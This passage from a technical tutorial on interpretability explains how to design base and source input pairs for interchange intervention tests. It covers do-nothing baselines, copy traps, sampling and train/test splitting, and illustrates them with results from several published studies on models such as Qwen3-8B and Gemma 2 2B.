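| Base | Source | Label | Do nothing | Copy | Always 0 | Swap Y | Output source's X | Reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | 1 | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | **1** | **1** | **1** |
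| (1,1) | (0,1) | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

Each of the six interventions fails on at least one row. The pair (1,0) with (1,1) is label-preserving, and without it the last two would pass. X is 1 in both inputs, so the swap should change nothing, and an output of 1 means the intervention did something other than replace the base's X with the source's.

The average over the panel still gives credit to wrong interventions. For example, always answering 0 passes two of the three rows and averages 67%. The lowest row score is 0% for all six wrong interventions. In a real experiment, each row stands for many prompts with the same pattern of bits, so the investigator can compute an accuracy for each row and report the lowest. Doan and colleagues report the lowest accuracy across their kinds of control pair, so that a kind on which the swap fails does not go unnoticed behind a high average.

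The price task shows how the rows translate into prompts. Its answer is "Yes" if the amount is above the lower bound AND below the upper bound. Let X be the comparison with the lower bound and Y the comparison with the upper one. An amount below the bracket is then (0,1), an amount above it is (1,0) and an amount inside it is (1,1). No amount is both below the lower bound and above the upper one, so (0,0) never occurs, and the panel doesn't need it. The panel becomes:

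- A base amount below its bracket and a source amount above its bracket. The expected answer is "Yes".
- A base amount above its bracket and a source amount inside its bracket. The expected answer is "No".
- A base amount inside its bracket and a source amount below its bracket. The expected answer is "No".

The first pair, with amounts of 1.50 and 9.50, is the one worked through in the previous section. It is the only one of the three that detects an intervention that always produces "No".

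A panel of this kind may not rule out explanations that its designer did not consider. In the two-neuron network from the 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues, for example, it is wrong to align X with the first neuron, which mixes both inputs. Yet this alignment passes all three rows. Working them by hand gives hidden sums of 1.88, 0.94 and 0.94, each on the correct side of the network's threshold of 1.8. Only the pair with base (0,1) and source (1,1) reveals the mistake, and it is not in the panel. Adding it as a fourth row takes little work. More generally, there are 2¹⁶ ways to assign outputs to the 16 cases, and 2¹³, or 8,192, of them match the three correct outputs. Most of these are implausible as descriptions of a network, but a neuron that mixes X and Y is plausible.

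The lowest score also tends to come out too low when each row has few prompts, because it comes from whichever row chance lowered the most. If the true accuracy is 90% on each of four rows and every row has 50 prompts, the lowest of the four observed accuracies will average around 86%. The investigator should therefore report the accuracy and the number of pairs for every row next to the minimum.

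The minimum also reflects only the rows included in it. For the variable that recorded whether the assumption and claim agreed, Doan and colleagues took the minimum over sources whose two sentences described the same event, and it was at least 99.3%. They also ran and reported a separate test on the sources that produced the failure.

### The inflation formula

Many published results give only an overall IIA. How much that number can hide depends on the share of label-preserving pairs. Let q be this share, r the accuracy on label-preserving pairs and a the accuracy on label-changing pairs. Then

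$$\mathrm{IIA}=q\,r+(1-q)\,a \qquad\text{and so}\qquad a=\frac{\mathrm{IIA}-q\,r}{1-q}$$

An intervention that does nothing has r = 1 and a = 0, so its IIA is q. This is the do-nothing score.

Suppose a study of the "and" task draws its pairs uniformly, so that q = 0.75, and reports an IIA of 0.85. The formula allows any of the following:

| Accuracy on label-preserving pairs (r) | Accuracy on label-changing pairs (a) |
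| --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 |

The intervention in the top row never changes an answer that should stay the same, but it usually leaves the answer unchanged when it should change. The one in the bottom row makes every change that the hypothesis predicts, but it also wrongly changes a fifth of the answers that should stay the same. The two have the same IIA, yet they call for different next steps. The first may target the wrong location, while the second may target the right location with too large a subspace. An intervention with r = 1 and a = 0.50 would have an IIA of 0.875, which is even higher than that of the one in the bottom row.

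With q = 0.75, each percentage point of r moves the inferred value of a by three points. So a reader can't recover a by assuming that r is "close to 1", and authors should report the two accuracies separately. If they haven't, setting r = 1 gives a lower bound:

$$a\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{IIA}-q}{1-q}$$

Here the bound is 0.40. It requires only q, which anyone with the causal model and the list of pairs can count. If the IIA is below q, the bound is negative and rules out nothing.

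RAVEL's separate Cause and Iso scores follow the same logic. An intervention that does nothing averages about 50% across the two, because it fails to change the attribute under test but leaves the others intact.

### How the do-nothing score depends on the task

A pair can be label-preserving for two reasons. Either the variable has the same value on base and source, or its value changes but the rest of the base makes the change irrelevant. The do-nothing score is therefore

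$$q=1-P(\text{value changes})\times P(\text{label changes}\mid\text{value changes})$$

In the "and" task, X differs between base and source in half of the cases. In half of those, the base's Y is 0, which fixes the output at 0. Swapping X therefore changes the output in only a quarter of all cases, so q is 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

In the addition example, q is much lower. The hypothesised variable is S1 = x + y, and any change in S1 changes the total, so the label stays the same only if the source's x′ + y′ equals the base's x + y, meaning that the changes in x and y cancel. With digits drawn uniformly from 0 to 9, this is as likely as the ties between two hypotheses in the previous section, so q is 6.7%.

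Copying the source's answer also scores poorly here, because the label x′ + y′ + z equals that answer only if z = z′, which happens 10% of the time.

The equality task from the 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues shows how much depends on the way inputs are drawn. The input is a sequence of four symbols w, x, y and z, and the answer is true if the two pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Suppose the hypothesised variable is whether w = x. A change in this variable always reverses the answer. If w and x match with probability p, independently in base and source, then

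$$q=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If the experimenter makes the pair match half the time, q is 50%. If the experimenter instead draws each symbol uniformly from an alphabet of 100, two symbols match with probability 0.01, and q is 0.0001 + 0.9801, or 98%. Nearly every base and source has w ≠ x, so the swap usually replaces "no match" with "no match". Always answering "true" also scores 98%, since almost every input consists of two unequal pairs.

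The table sets these cases side by side. The final column applies the lower bound to an IIA of 0.85.

| Task and variable | Value changes | Do-nothing score (q) | Copying scores | Least a if IIA is 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X AND Y, swapping X, even bits | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0.40 |
| Digit addition, swapping S1 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 10% | 0.84 |
| Equality task, half of the pairs match | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
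| Equality task, 100 symbols at random | 2% | 98% | 98% | No bound |

An IIA of 0.85 is thus strong evidence of an effect in digit addition and moderate evidence in the balanced equality task, but when the symbols are drawn at random from a large alphabet, it is lower than the score of an intervention that does nothing. In that case, even an IIA of 0.99 could mean that the intervention succeeds on only about half of the label-changing pairs. A sample of 1,000 pairs would contain only about 20 of these, too few to measure the success rate on them to better than roughly ten percentage points either way. A search such as DAS would have the same problem during training, since a subspace with no effect already gives the correct label for 98% of its examples.

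Geiger and colleagues avoided the extreme case by balancing their datasets so that "true" and "false" were equally common as labels. But balanced labels don't determine q. Suppose every source agrees with its base about whether w = x, while y and z match in half of the bases. Half of the labels are then "true", but every pair is label-preserving, so an intervention that does nothing scores 100%. The published scores suggest that this did not happen. In the third layer, where the search for the left-hand equality failed, the IIA was 0.50 in all six settings, which is what an ineffective swap would score if q were one half. If q was one half, a first-layer score of 0.85 from a network with 16 neurons per layer implies accuracy of at least 0.70 on label-changing pairs.

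The do-nothing score can also vary between variables of the same task. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason a random subspace scored higher under two of their four causal models of the price task than under the other two. In the grid of four digits from the previous section, most changes are irrelevant. If all digits are uniform and the hypothesised variable is the bottom-left digit, its value changes in 90% of pairs, but the pointer selects it in only 30% of bases. The label therefore changes in 27% of pairs, and doing nothing scores 73%. An investigator who compares two hypotheses by their IIA therefore needs to know q for each.

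### When the network gets the base wrong

All of these do-nothing scores assume that the network answers the base correctly. If it doesn't, leaving its output alone fails on a label-preserving pair. On a label-changing pair, the mistake may happen to coincide with the label. Suppose the network's accuracy on bases is A, the same for both kinds of pair, and the task has only two answers. A wrong answer to a label-changing base is then always the counterfactual label, and doing nothing scores

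$$qA+(1-q)(1-A)$$

At q = 0.75 and A = 0.85, this comes to 67.5%, compared with 75% for a perfect network. When a task has many possible answers, a mistake rarely matches the label, and the score is closer to qA, or 64%.

When the network gets every base wrong, an ineffective swap succeeds only on label-changing pairs instead of label-preserving ones. A is zero, so with two answers the swap scores 1 − q. Wu and colleagues ran a test using only prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly and found an IIA as high as 0.71. They rightly observe that this is far above the network's accuracy on those prompts, which is zero by construction. But an ineffective swap would also score above zero there, by an amount that depends on the share of label-changing pairs.

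Geiger and colleagues (2021) kept only examples that the network labelled correctly, which makes the do-nothing score exactly q, and counted successes only on pairs whose label changes. An investigator who wants to keep examples the network gets wrong can measure the do-nothing score by running the network once on each base, with no swap, and comparing the output with the counterfactual label. Muratore and Mathis report such a score, 25.6%, for their science questions.

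## Methods of sampling pairs

Once investigators know which kinds of pair a test needs, they can draw pairs at random and filter them, choose the variable's values first and build inputs that produce them, or fill a quota for each kind of pair. These methods take different amounts of work, and each over-represents some inputs.

### Drawing at random and filtering

1. Draw a base and a source independently from the pool of inputs.
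2. Run the causal model to get the base's label, the source's label and the counterfactual label.
3. Keep the pair if it is of the wanted kind, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until there are enough pairs.

If a fraction p of random pairs are of the wanted kind, finding one takes 1/p draws on average. For label-changing pairs, that is about 1.07 draws in digit addition, 4 for logical "and", and 50 in the equality task with 100 symbols. Even 50 draws take little compute, because only the causal model has to run. If the investigator also wants only inputs that the network answers correctly, it is more efficient to run the network once on each input before pairing. A pool of 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 runs but gives almost a million ordered pairs.

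Filtering the pairs biases the sample. In the grid of four digits, with the bottom-left digit as the hypothesised variable, a filter for label-changing pairs keeps only bases whose pointer is 4, 5 or 6. The test then never checks that the swap leaves the answer unchanged under the other pointers. Filters on the network's accuracy also narrow the inputs. Wu and colleagues drew the amounts for the price task uniformly from 0.00 to 9.99, but kept only brackets between 2.50 and 7.50 wide because Alpaca made errors outside that range. Their main results therefore don't cover narrower or wider brackets.

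### Building inputs to fit

1. Choose the hypothesised variable's value on the base and on the source.
2. Choose values for anything else that affects the output.
3. Draw each input at random from those that produce the chosen values.
4. Run the causal model to compute the counterfactual label.

In the equality task, the program makes a source with w = x by writing one random symbol twice, and a base with w ≠ x by choosing two different symbols. It discards no samples, even if such pairs would be rare under random sampling. The main effort is writing a generator that constructs an input from a given value, which is easy for symbols and numbers but harder for sentences.

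Geiger and colleagues needed such a generator for their experiment on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". One of their causal models stored the identity of a word, so a swap would put the source's word next to the base's. Randomly drawn words could produce pairs such as "car" and "tree", for which the causal model has no clear label. They therefore picked a source word that was more general or more specific than the word in the base's first sentence, and put it into a sentence template from the training data.

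The way values are chosen can distort the distribution of inputs. Suppose an experimenter testing S1 = x + y draws the sum uniformly from 0 to 18, then picks x and y at random among the digits that give it. Only (9,9) gives 18, so it supplies 5.3% of all inputs, while (4,5), one of ten combinations that give 9, supplies 0.5%. If the digits were drawn at random, each combination would supply 1%. A subspace that works only for extreme digits would therefore look better than it is. Drawing each sum as often as it occurs with random digits removes the distortion but makes extreme sums rare again.

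### Filling quotas

1. List the combinations of the variable's value on the base, its value on the source, the base's label and the counterfactual label. Add the source's label if copying is a concern.
2. Strike out combinations that cannot occur.
3. Fill each remaining combination with the same number of pairs, by either of the procedures above.
4. Compute the accuracy for each combination.

When pairs are drawn at random, the number of draws needed depends on the rarest kind of pair. In the "and" task, some kinds make up one pair in 16, so collecting 50 pairs of such a kind takes about 800 draws. In the equality task with 100 symbols, w = x holds in both base and source in one pair out of 10,000. Collecting 50 of those would take about half a million draws, so it is better to build them directly.

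Quotas give rare pairs as much weight as common ones, so the plain average no longer estimates the IIA on randomly drawn pairs. To recover that figure, weight each combination's accuracy a_k by its natural frequency p_k:

$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{random}}=\sum_k p_k\,a_k$$

For example, suppose a swap in the equality task is always right when w = x has the same truth value on base and source, and right half the time when it differs. Equal quotas for the four combinations of truth values give an average accuracy of 75%. Weighting the combinations by natural frequency gives 99%, because the truth values rarely differ. Both figures are correct, but the quota average is more useful here because it shows the failures more clearly.

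Quotas balance only the listed properties. If the pairs in one combination happen to have longer prompts or wider price brackets than those in another, this may cause a difference in accuracy between the two.

### Two published recipes

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, built inputs backwards from the expected answer. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a single running state forward. Theirs read up to nine random tokens, from a vocabulary of 30, and then had to repeat them. The state at the end of the input therefore had to hold the whole sequence, and the hypothesis was that each position in the sequence has its own subspace there. They made each pair as follows:

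1. Draw a target sequence at random.
2. Select each position with probability one half.
3. To make the base, copy the target and replace the tokens at the selected positions with random ones.
4. To make the source, copy the target and replace the tokens at the other positions with random ones.

In one example, the target is "b d a c" and the selected positions are 1 and 3. The base is "X d Y c" and the source is "b 4 a 1". Replacing the base's subspaces for positions 1 and 3 with the source's should make the network output "b d a c". The target is the counterfactual label, and it is known before anyone runs a causal model.

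The recipe costs almost nothing, and it produces few uninformative pairs. An intervention that does nothing gives the right output only if the base happens to equal the target. At each position, this happens if the position was not selected or if the random replacement is the original token. With uniform replacements, the chance for a sequence of length L is

$$\left(\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac1{30}\right)^{L}=\left(\frac{31}{60}\right)^{L}$$

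which is 7% for four tokens and 0.3% for nine. By symmetry, copying the source's answer succeeds equally rarely. Each pair also checks that the swap leaves the unselected positions alone, because the whole output has to match.

The study's second hypothesis was that the network stores overlapping pairs of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams. A token in the middle of the sequence belongs to two bigrams, so changing it means swapping both, and its neighbours must be the same in base and source. Csordás and colleagues therefore changed only one token at a time. They note that changing several would replace most of the subspaces at once and make the task artificially easy.

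This adjustment makes the two hypotheses harder to compare. For networks with 256 hidden units, accuracy was 0.18 for single tokens and 0.97 for bigrams. But the single-token test usually required several swapped tokens to be correct, while the bigram test required only one. If a typical pair in the single-token test swapped three tokens and errors on them were independent, an accuracy of 0.18 would correspond to about 0.56 per token. That is still well below 0.97, so the bigram hypothesis probably fits these networks better, but by less than the difference between 0.18 and 0.97.

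Tao and colleagues could not work backwards in this way, since no program can generate a sentence that a language model is certain to classify as "true". Instead, they ran the network once on each prompt, then paired each source that produced the output "true" with a base that produced "dog". Because this method uses the network's actual outputs, it guarantees a change of output even on prompts that the network classifies incorrectly.

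The weakness of this recipe is that it can reuse the same bases many times. Tao and colleagues took 300 test examples from each dataset. If a network answered "dog" to only 30 examples in one format and "true" to 270 in the other, each of the 30 bases would have to be paired with about nine sources. They generally kept to settings where the network's accuracy was above 0.7, to limit the effect of networks that mostly guess.

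The base and source prompts also contained different cases to classify, so the information needed for the answer came only from the source. If both had contained the same case, the network could have produced the expected word from the base prompt alone, without using the swapped activations.

### Minimal pairs and freely drawn sources

Many investigators prefer minimal pairs, in which the source differs from the base only in the hypothesised variable. Such pairs appear well controlled, but they provably miss one kind of error.

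Let V(x) be the value of the hypothesised variable on input x, and let R(x) be everything else about x that affects the causal model's output without passing through V. The output is then some function f of the two:

$$C(x)=f\big(V(x),\,R(x)\big)$$

The counterfactual label takes V from the source and R from the base. In a minimal pair R(b) = R(s), so

$$C_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=f\big(V(s),R(b)\big)=f\big(V(s),R(s)\big)=C(s)$$

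When the counterfactual label is the source's own label, replacing every activation in a layer with its value on the source makes the remaining layers compute what they would have computed on the source, so the network outputs its answer to the source. If that answer is correct, it matches the counterfactual label and the pair counts as a success.

Copying the source's whole state therefore passes the test on every minimal pair whose source the network answers correctly, even if no part of the network carries the hypothesised variable separately. In the addition example, take the base (1,2,3) and the source (4,5,3). The label for a swap of x + y is 9 + 3 = 12, which is also the source's own sum. The two rarely match when the source is drawn freely. Wu's *A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction* uses 1 + 2 + 3 and 2 + 3 + 4, whose sums are 6 and 9. Swapping the first partial sum gives 8 in one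 direction and 7 in the other, so copying the whole state fails in both directions, as does changing nothing.

Results from MIB show the practical difference. Its multiple-choice test, with the position of the correct option as the hypothesised variable, contains pairs in which only that position differs, pairs in which only the option letters differ, and pairs in which both do. When only the position differs, the two questions share their letters, and the expected answer is the source's own. Muratore and Mathis broke the scores down in this way for three kinds of training at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B:

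| What differs | Pairs | Network's full distribution | Network's top option | DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position only | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Letters only | 35 | 91.4% | 81.0% | 89.5% |
| Both | 37 | 79.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

A test made only of the first kind would have given all three subspaces a perfect score. DAS and the full distribution differ most in the bottom row, which separates position from letter. Muratore and Mathis also separately counted results on a larger set of test pairs than the 122 the benchmark scores. This set includes 44 pairs that differ in both respects and whose expected letter is not the source's own. Copying the entire activation vector at the same site gave the expected letter on 45.5% of these pairs, compared with 66.7% to 77.3% for the learned subspaces.

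There are still good reasons to use minimal pairs. When a swap fails on a minimal pair, few differences between the inputs could explain the failure. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for directions in the activations that make a model decline to answer, gives another reason. It compares pairs made by changing one slot in a sentence with pairs made from separate datasets. For harmful requests, for example, the second method takes prompts the model should refuse from AdvBench and prompts it is allowed to answer from Alpaca's instruction data. The two sets share neither templates nor topics, so a direction that separates them may reflect those differences as well as the decision to refuse.

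Topic and template cause trouble in that case because they are correlated with the variable. Drawing both inputs from one mixed pool makes the other differences between them vary independently of the variable, which removes the problem. These differences are even useful in a test, because a subspace that carries the topic along with the variable will fail on some freely drawn pairs, as it should.

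Minimal pairs also make it easier to decide where to swap. If two prompts differ only in one word, and that word has the same number of tokens in both, every token in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Prompts of different lengths don't line up this way, so Tao and colleagues swapped only at the last token, which every prompt has. Wu and colleagues kept the wording fixed and wrote every price with one digit before the point and two after it, so they could draw the numbers freely without changing the token positions. Where the task allows it, a fixed template with every slot filled at random seems the best compromise.

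Investigators can look for near-minimal pairs of natural text in existing data. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses two kinds of pair from *CEBaB*, a dataset of reviews labelled by concept. People created 19,684 training pairs by editing sentences to change a concept. A program found another 74,574 by searching the training set for sentences whose labels matched except for one. Searching takes less work and yields more pairs, but the paired sentences can still differ in any respect the labels don't cover. The training data also included pairs of identical sentences, for which the output should not change.

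### Pairs for training and pairs for testing

A method such as DAS uses pairs first to find a subspace and then to test it. The training pairs should include enough varied examples for the search to find the right subspace, while the test pairs should be ones on which wrong subspaces fail. A set that works well for training can therefore be a poor test.

Muratore and Mathis studied the first purpose by testing how much the pairing in MIB's fixed list contributes to training. They used the multiple-choice task at one layer and token position in Gemma 2 2B, with three training runs per condition. They varied the pairs separately from the expected answer, which was either the correct answer or the network's own distribution.

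| Training pairs | Expected answer | IIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark's pairs | Correct answer | 91.40% |
| Same bases and sources, shuffled | Correct answer | 90.06% |
| Benchmark's pairs | Network's own | 89.94% |
| Same bases and sources, shuffled | Network's own | 89.87% |
| Sources drawn from the 108 bases | Network's own | 84.24% |
| Random pairs from 383 prompts | Network's own | 90.84% |

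Shuffling which source went with which base lowered the score by 1.34 points when the labels were correct answers and by 0.07 points when they were the network's own answers. The test had 122 pairs, so each pair counts for about 0.8 points, and both losses are smaller than two pairs. Restricting the sources to the 108 prompts that the list uses as bases lowered the score by a further 5.63 points, or about seven pairs. When random pairing drew on all 383 prompts that the network answers correctly, it scored within 0.56 points of the benchmark's pairs with correct answers. The standard deviations for those two conditions were 0.9 and 0.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

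Muratore and Mathis conclude that the list is useful mostly for the pool of sources it provides. The results are consistent with this, although the larger pools differ from the 108 bases in content as well as size. For random pairing, they draw a new derangement, a shuffle that never pairs a prompt with itself, for every batch. Over many batches, each prompt is paired with many different sources. With 383 prompts there are 146,306 possible ordered pairs, while the benchmark's list has 251 pairs after prompts that the network gets wrong are removed.

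The experiment didn't test whether pairing matters in a test set, because it evaluated every condition in the table on the same fixed pairs from MIB, including those in which position and letters both differ. The breakdown in the previous table, from the same layer and task, shows that scores depend on which pairs are in the test set. DAS would score 100% on the position-only pairs and 85.6% on the pairs in which both differ, a gap ten times the larger of the two losses from shuffling the training pairs. The ranking would also change, since training on the full distribution scores higher than DAS on the letters-only pairs and lower when both differ.

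The result for training may not carry over to other tasks either. With four options and evenly distributed positions, three quarters of random pairs change the hypothesised variable, so random pairing provides many useful training examples. In the equality task with 100 symbols, only 2% do, so random pairs would make a poor training set.

### Keeping training and test items apart

When the search has many free parameters, a perfect score on the training pairs is weaker evidence than a perfect score on new pairs. Geiger and colleagues made separate test sets, but the accuracies in their main tables come from the training data. This probably matters little for the equality task, where rotating a layer of 16 neurons takes 120 free parameters and there were 640,000 training pairs. It matters more for their sentence experiment, which rotated 768 activations. That rotation takes about 295,000 parameters,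 and there were 24,000 training pairs for one causal model and 10,000 for each of the others.

Randomly dividing a list of pairs into training and test sets isn't enough, because the same item can occur in pairs in both sets. Suppose an investigator draws 1,000 random pairs from 100 questions and sets aside 200 pairs for testing. The chance that a particular question is in none of the 800 training pairs is 0.98⁸⁰⁰, or about one in ten million. Every test pair is new, but both of its questions almost certainly appear in the training pairs, so a subspace that has merely adapted to those questions could pass the test.

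The remedy is to split the items before pairing them:

1. Decide what counts as an item, such as a question, a city, a word or a combination of numbers.
2. Remove duplicates, including the same text under different identifiers.
3. Assign each item to training, validation or test.
4. Draw both the base and the source from the same part.
5. Use the validation pairs to choose the layer, the number of dimensions and the stopping point, and use the test pairs only once those choices are final.

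Splitting the 100 questions into 80 for training and 20 for testing leaves 6,320 ordered training pairs and 380 ordered test pairs. The other 3,200 pairs must be discarded because each combines a training question with a test question.

Muratore and Mathis followed a strict version of this procedure on their science questions. They removed four test questions whose text also occurred in the training set, then arranged the remaining 1,178 into 589 pairs. Each question appeared in only one pair, which makes the test pairs close to independent of each other.

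A large number of interventions can give a false impression of precision if they are not independent. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of how models that read both text and images handle spatial facts, ran 384 interventions and never got the predicted output. The paper describes these as repeated interventions on 16 pairs. If they had been independent, zero successes in 384 attempts would rule out a success rate above about 0.8% at the 95% level. If all interventions on a pair succeed or fail together, there are in effect 16 attempts, which rule out only rates above 17%.

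What counts as an item depends on what the subspace might have memorised. Wu and colleagues used 20,000 examples for training, 200 for choosing the best checkpoint and 1,000 for the final test, all from the same generator. They then held out a whole price bracket, training on prices from 5.49 to 8.49 and testing on prices from 2.51 to 5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the training bracket and 0.95 on the held-out one. The subspaces they found in a network with random weights had an IIA of up to 0.69, but this fell to zero on the tests with changed prompts.

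Holding out items can change the kinds of input in the test. Csordás and colleagues made sure that no test sequence was also among their million training sequences. But with 30 symbols there are only 30 sequences of one token, 900 of two and 27,000 of three. If all lengths from one to nine were equally likely, the training set would have contained practically all of these, leaving only sequences of four or more tokens for the test. In this case the change helps, because doing nothing succeeds most often on short sequences. An investigator should still recount the kinds of pair after the split, since their proportions may have changed.

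## Pairs that tell the hypothesised variable from its rivals

A test set can contain only fresh items and have a do-nothing score near zero, yet still leave open which variable the swap carried over. This can happen in the earlier task, where a language model judges a claim against an assumption. In the base, both sentences are "John visited PlaceA", so the answer is "true". In the source, the assumption is the same but the claim is "John did not visit PlaceA", so the answer is "false". The investigator swaps a subspace that supposedly carries the claim's polarity (whether it affirms or denies the event), and the answer to the base becomes "false", as predicted.

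The subspace may carry the claim's polarity, but it may instead carry the source's final answer, the polarities of both sentences, or a correlated variable such as whether the two sentences agree. All these explanations predict "false" here, so more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. The investigator needs pairs on which the rival explanations predict a different answer from the polarity hypothesis.

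### A hypothesis with four variables

Doan and colleagues designed such pairs for a task in which each prompt lists three assumptions and one claim, and asks whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. Each sentence has a subject, a verb and an object, and its polarity depends on whether it contains "did not". They hypothesise that the model looks for an assumption about the same event as the claim, compares the two polarities if it finds one, and answers "undetermined" if it finds none, whatever the polarities are.

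Let p_a be the polarity of the assumption and p_c that of the claim, each +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negative one. Their product ρ is the relative polarity, which is +1 when the sentences agree. Let m be 1 if the assumption and the claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The causal model's output is then

$$y=g(m\,\rho)=g(m\,p_a\,p_c)$$

where g turns +1 into "true", −1 into "false" and 0 into "undetermined". Doan and colleagues call m a gate. When it is closed (m = 0), polarity has no effect on the answer.

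Any of the four variables can be the hypothesised one. The counterfactual label takes that variable from the source (s) and the rest from the base (b):

| Hypothesised variable | Counterfactual label |
| --- | --- |
| Claim polarity | $g(m^b\,p_a^b\,p_c^s)$ |
| Assumption polarity | $g(m^b\,p_a^s\,p_c^b)$ |
| Relative polarity | $g(m^b\,\rho^s)$ |
| Event match | $g(m^s\,\rho^b)$ |

Many models of this size can't do the task. Of the seven that Doan and colleagues tried, three exceeded 85% on all their preliminary tests, and two others answered "true" almost every time. The causal analysis covers Qwen3-8B, which answered 98.9% of the three-assumption prompts correctly, and Phi-4 Mini, which answered 89.4% correctly. For each variable, the researchers trained 64-dimensional DAS subspaces at every second layer, at both the last token of the claim and the token after "Answer:", where the model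 is about to respond.

### Five kinds of pair for claim polarity

The test of claim polarity uses five kinds of pair. The examples below show only the relevant assumption. The first three use the base from the opening example, where "John visited PlaceA" is both the assumption and the claim.

- **Claim only.** The source's claim is "John did not visit PlaceA" and its assumption is unchanged. The label is "false".
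- **Both polarities.** The source's assumption and claim are both "John did not visit PlaceA", so its own answer is "true". The label is "false", because only the claim's polarity should carry over and the base's assumption is still affirmative.
- **Assumption only.** The source's assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA" and its claim is "John visited PlaceA", so its own answer is "false". The label is "true", because the claim's polarity is the same in both inputs.
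- **Closed gate.** In both inputs the assumption is "John visited PlaceB", which doesn't match the claim about PlaceA. The source's claim is negative and the base's is affirmative. The label is "undetermined".
- **Copy trap.** The base is the same as in the closed-gate pair. The source's assumption is "John visited PlaceA" and its claim is "John did not visit PlaceA", so its own answer is "false". The label is still "undetermined", because the base's gate is closed.

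Working the pairs by hand gives the outputs of four wrong interventions. Outputs that differ from the label are in bold.

| Pair | Label | Swap assumption polarity | Swap relative polarity | Copy the source's answer | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | False | **True** | False | False | **True** |
| Both polarities | False | False | **True** | **True** | **True** |
| Assumption only | True | **False** | **False** | **False** | True |
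| Closed gate | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Copy trap | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | **False** | Undetermined |

The claim-only pair can't distinguish claim polarity from relative polarity or from the source's answer, but the "both polarities" and "assumption only" pairs can. Swapping both polarities gives the same outputs as swapping relative polarity, so these two pairs also expose an intervention that wrongly swaps both. The closed-gate pair exposes none of the four wrong interventions, but it exposes a swap that writes the claim's polarity straight into the answer, since that would produce "false".

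Three wrong interventions still average 60% over the five kinds of pair: swapping relative polarity, swapping assumption polarity, and doing nothing. Relative polarity fits the training data even better. Doan and colleagues drew 60% of the training pairs for claim polarity from the claim-only kind and 10% from each of the others, so a subspace that carries relative polarity would fit 80% of them.

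### Sources with a different answer from the label

With three possible answers, one pair can distinguish the right swap from both copying the source's answer and doing nothing. To test assumption polarity, for example, Doan and colleagues use sources with a closed gate. Suppose the base again has "John visited PlaceA" as both assumption and claim, and the source's assumption is "John did not visit PlaceB". The source's answer is "undetermined", but the label is "false", because the base's gate is open and its assumption should now count as negative. An output of "true" means the swap did nothing, and "undetermined" suggests it copied the source's answer or carried over the product mρ, which is zero in the source.

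The same test also includes pairs that differ in the polarity of an assumption unrelated to the claim. Swapping activations between these inputs should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer changed, the swapped activations would be carrying a general signal about negation in the prompt.

In the anti-copy pair for the event match, the base has the assumption "John visited PlaceB" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", so its answer is "undetermined". The source has the same claim but the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA", so its answer is "false". Carrying over only the match opens the base's gate, and the label is "true" because both of the base's sentences are affirmative. In a second kind of anti-copy pair, the gate is open in both inputs but the assumptions have opposite polarities. Carrying over the match should then leave the base's answer unchanged, although the source's answer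 is different.

Relative polarity is harder to test because, when both inputs have an open gate, the label is g(ρ) with the source's value of ρ, which is always the source's own answer. These pairs can rule out either single polarity as the variable, but they cannot rule out copying the source's answer. Doan and colleagues accept this and describe their finding as indistinguishable from an abstract decision between "true" and "false".

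An investigator can also count copied answers directly. Muratore and Mathis did this on their 44 multiple-choice pairs whose expected letter differed from the source's letter. The model gave the source's letter in 5.3% of these pairs after the DAS swap, 13.6% after they copied the whole activation vector, and 6.8% when they changed nothing. These rates show no sign that swapping the DAS subspace copies the source's letter.

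Copying is even easier to recognise when the two prompts use different answer symbols. When Muratore and Mathis used lowercase letters in the source and uppercase letters in the base, no learned subspace produced the source's lowercase letter in any of 150 pairs. When the source used letters and the base used digits, copying the whole vector produced the source's letter in 44% of pairs, although that letter was not among the base's options.

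### The lowest score across the controls

Doan and colleagues compute IIA separately for each kind of pair and average it over three training runs. They then take the lowest average among the kinds that identify the variable. This minimum, which they call the confirmatory IIA, works like the minimum over the panel for logical "and". For claim polarity, the identifying kinds are "claim only", "both polarities" and "assumption only".

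They also test whether the model depends on each subspace by replacing its contents with those from randomly chosen inputs. They compare the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from doing the same to a random subspace of equal size. The table gives the confirmatory IIA in per cent and the extra loss in percentage points.

| Variable | Model | IIA, end of claim | IIA, answer token | Extra loss, end of claim | Extra loss, answer token |
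| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim polarity | Qwen3-8B | 88.1 | 13.3 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| Claim polarity | Phi-4 Mini | 77.0 | 52.4 | 35.7 | 34.7 |
| Assumption polarity | Qwen3-8B | 70.2 | 15.3 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| Assumption polarity | Phi-4 Mini | 68.3 | 41.7 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| Relative polarity | Qwen3-8B | 99.9 | 99.3 | 59.6 | 64.4 |
| Relative polarity | Phi-4 Mini | 99.8 | 99.4 | 50.2 | 54.0 |
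| Event match | Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 62.9 | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Event match | Phi-4 Mini | 88.4 | 68.9 | 42.8 | 45.3 |

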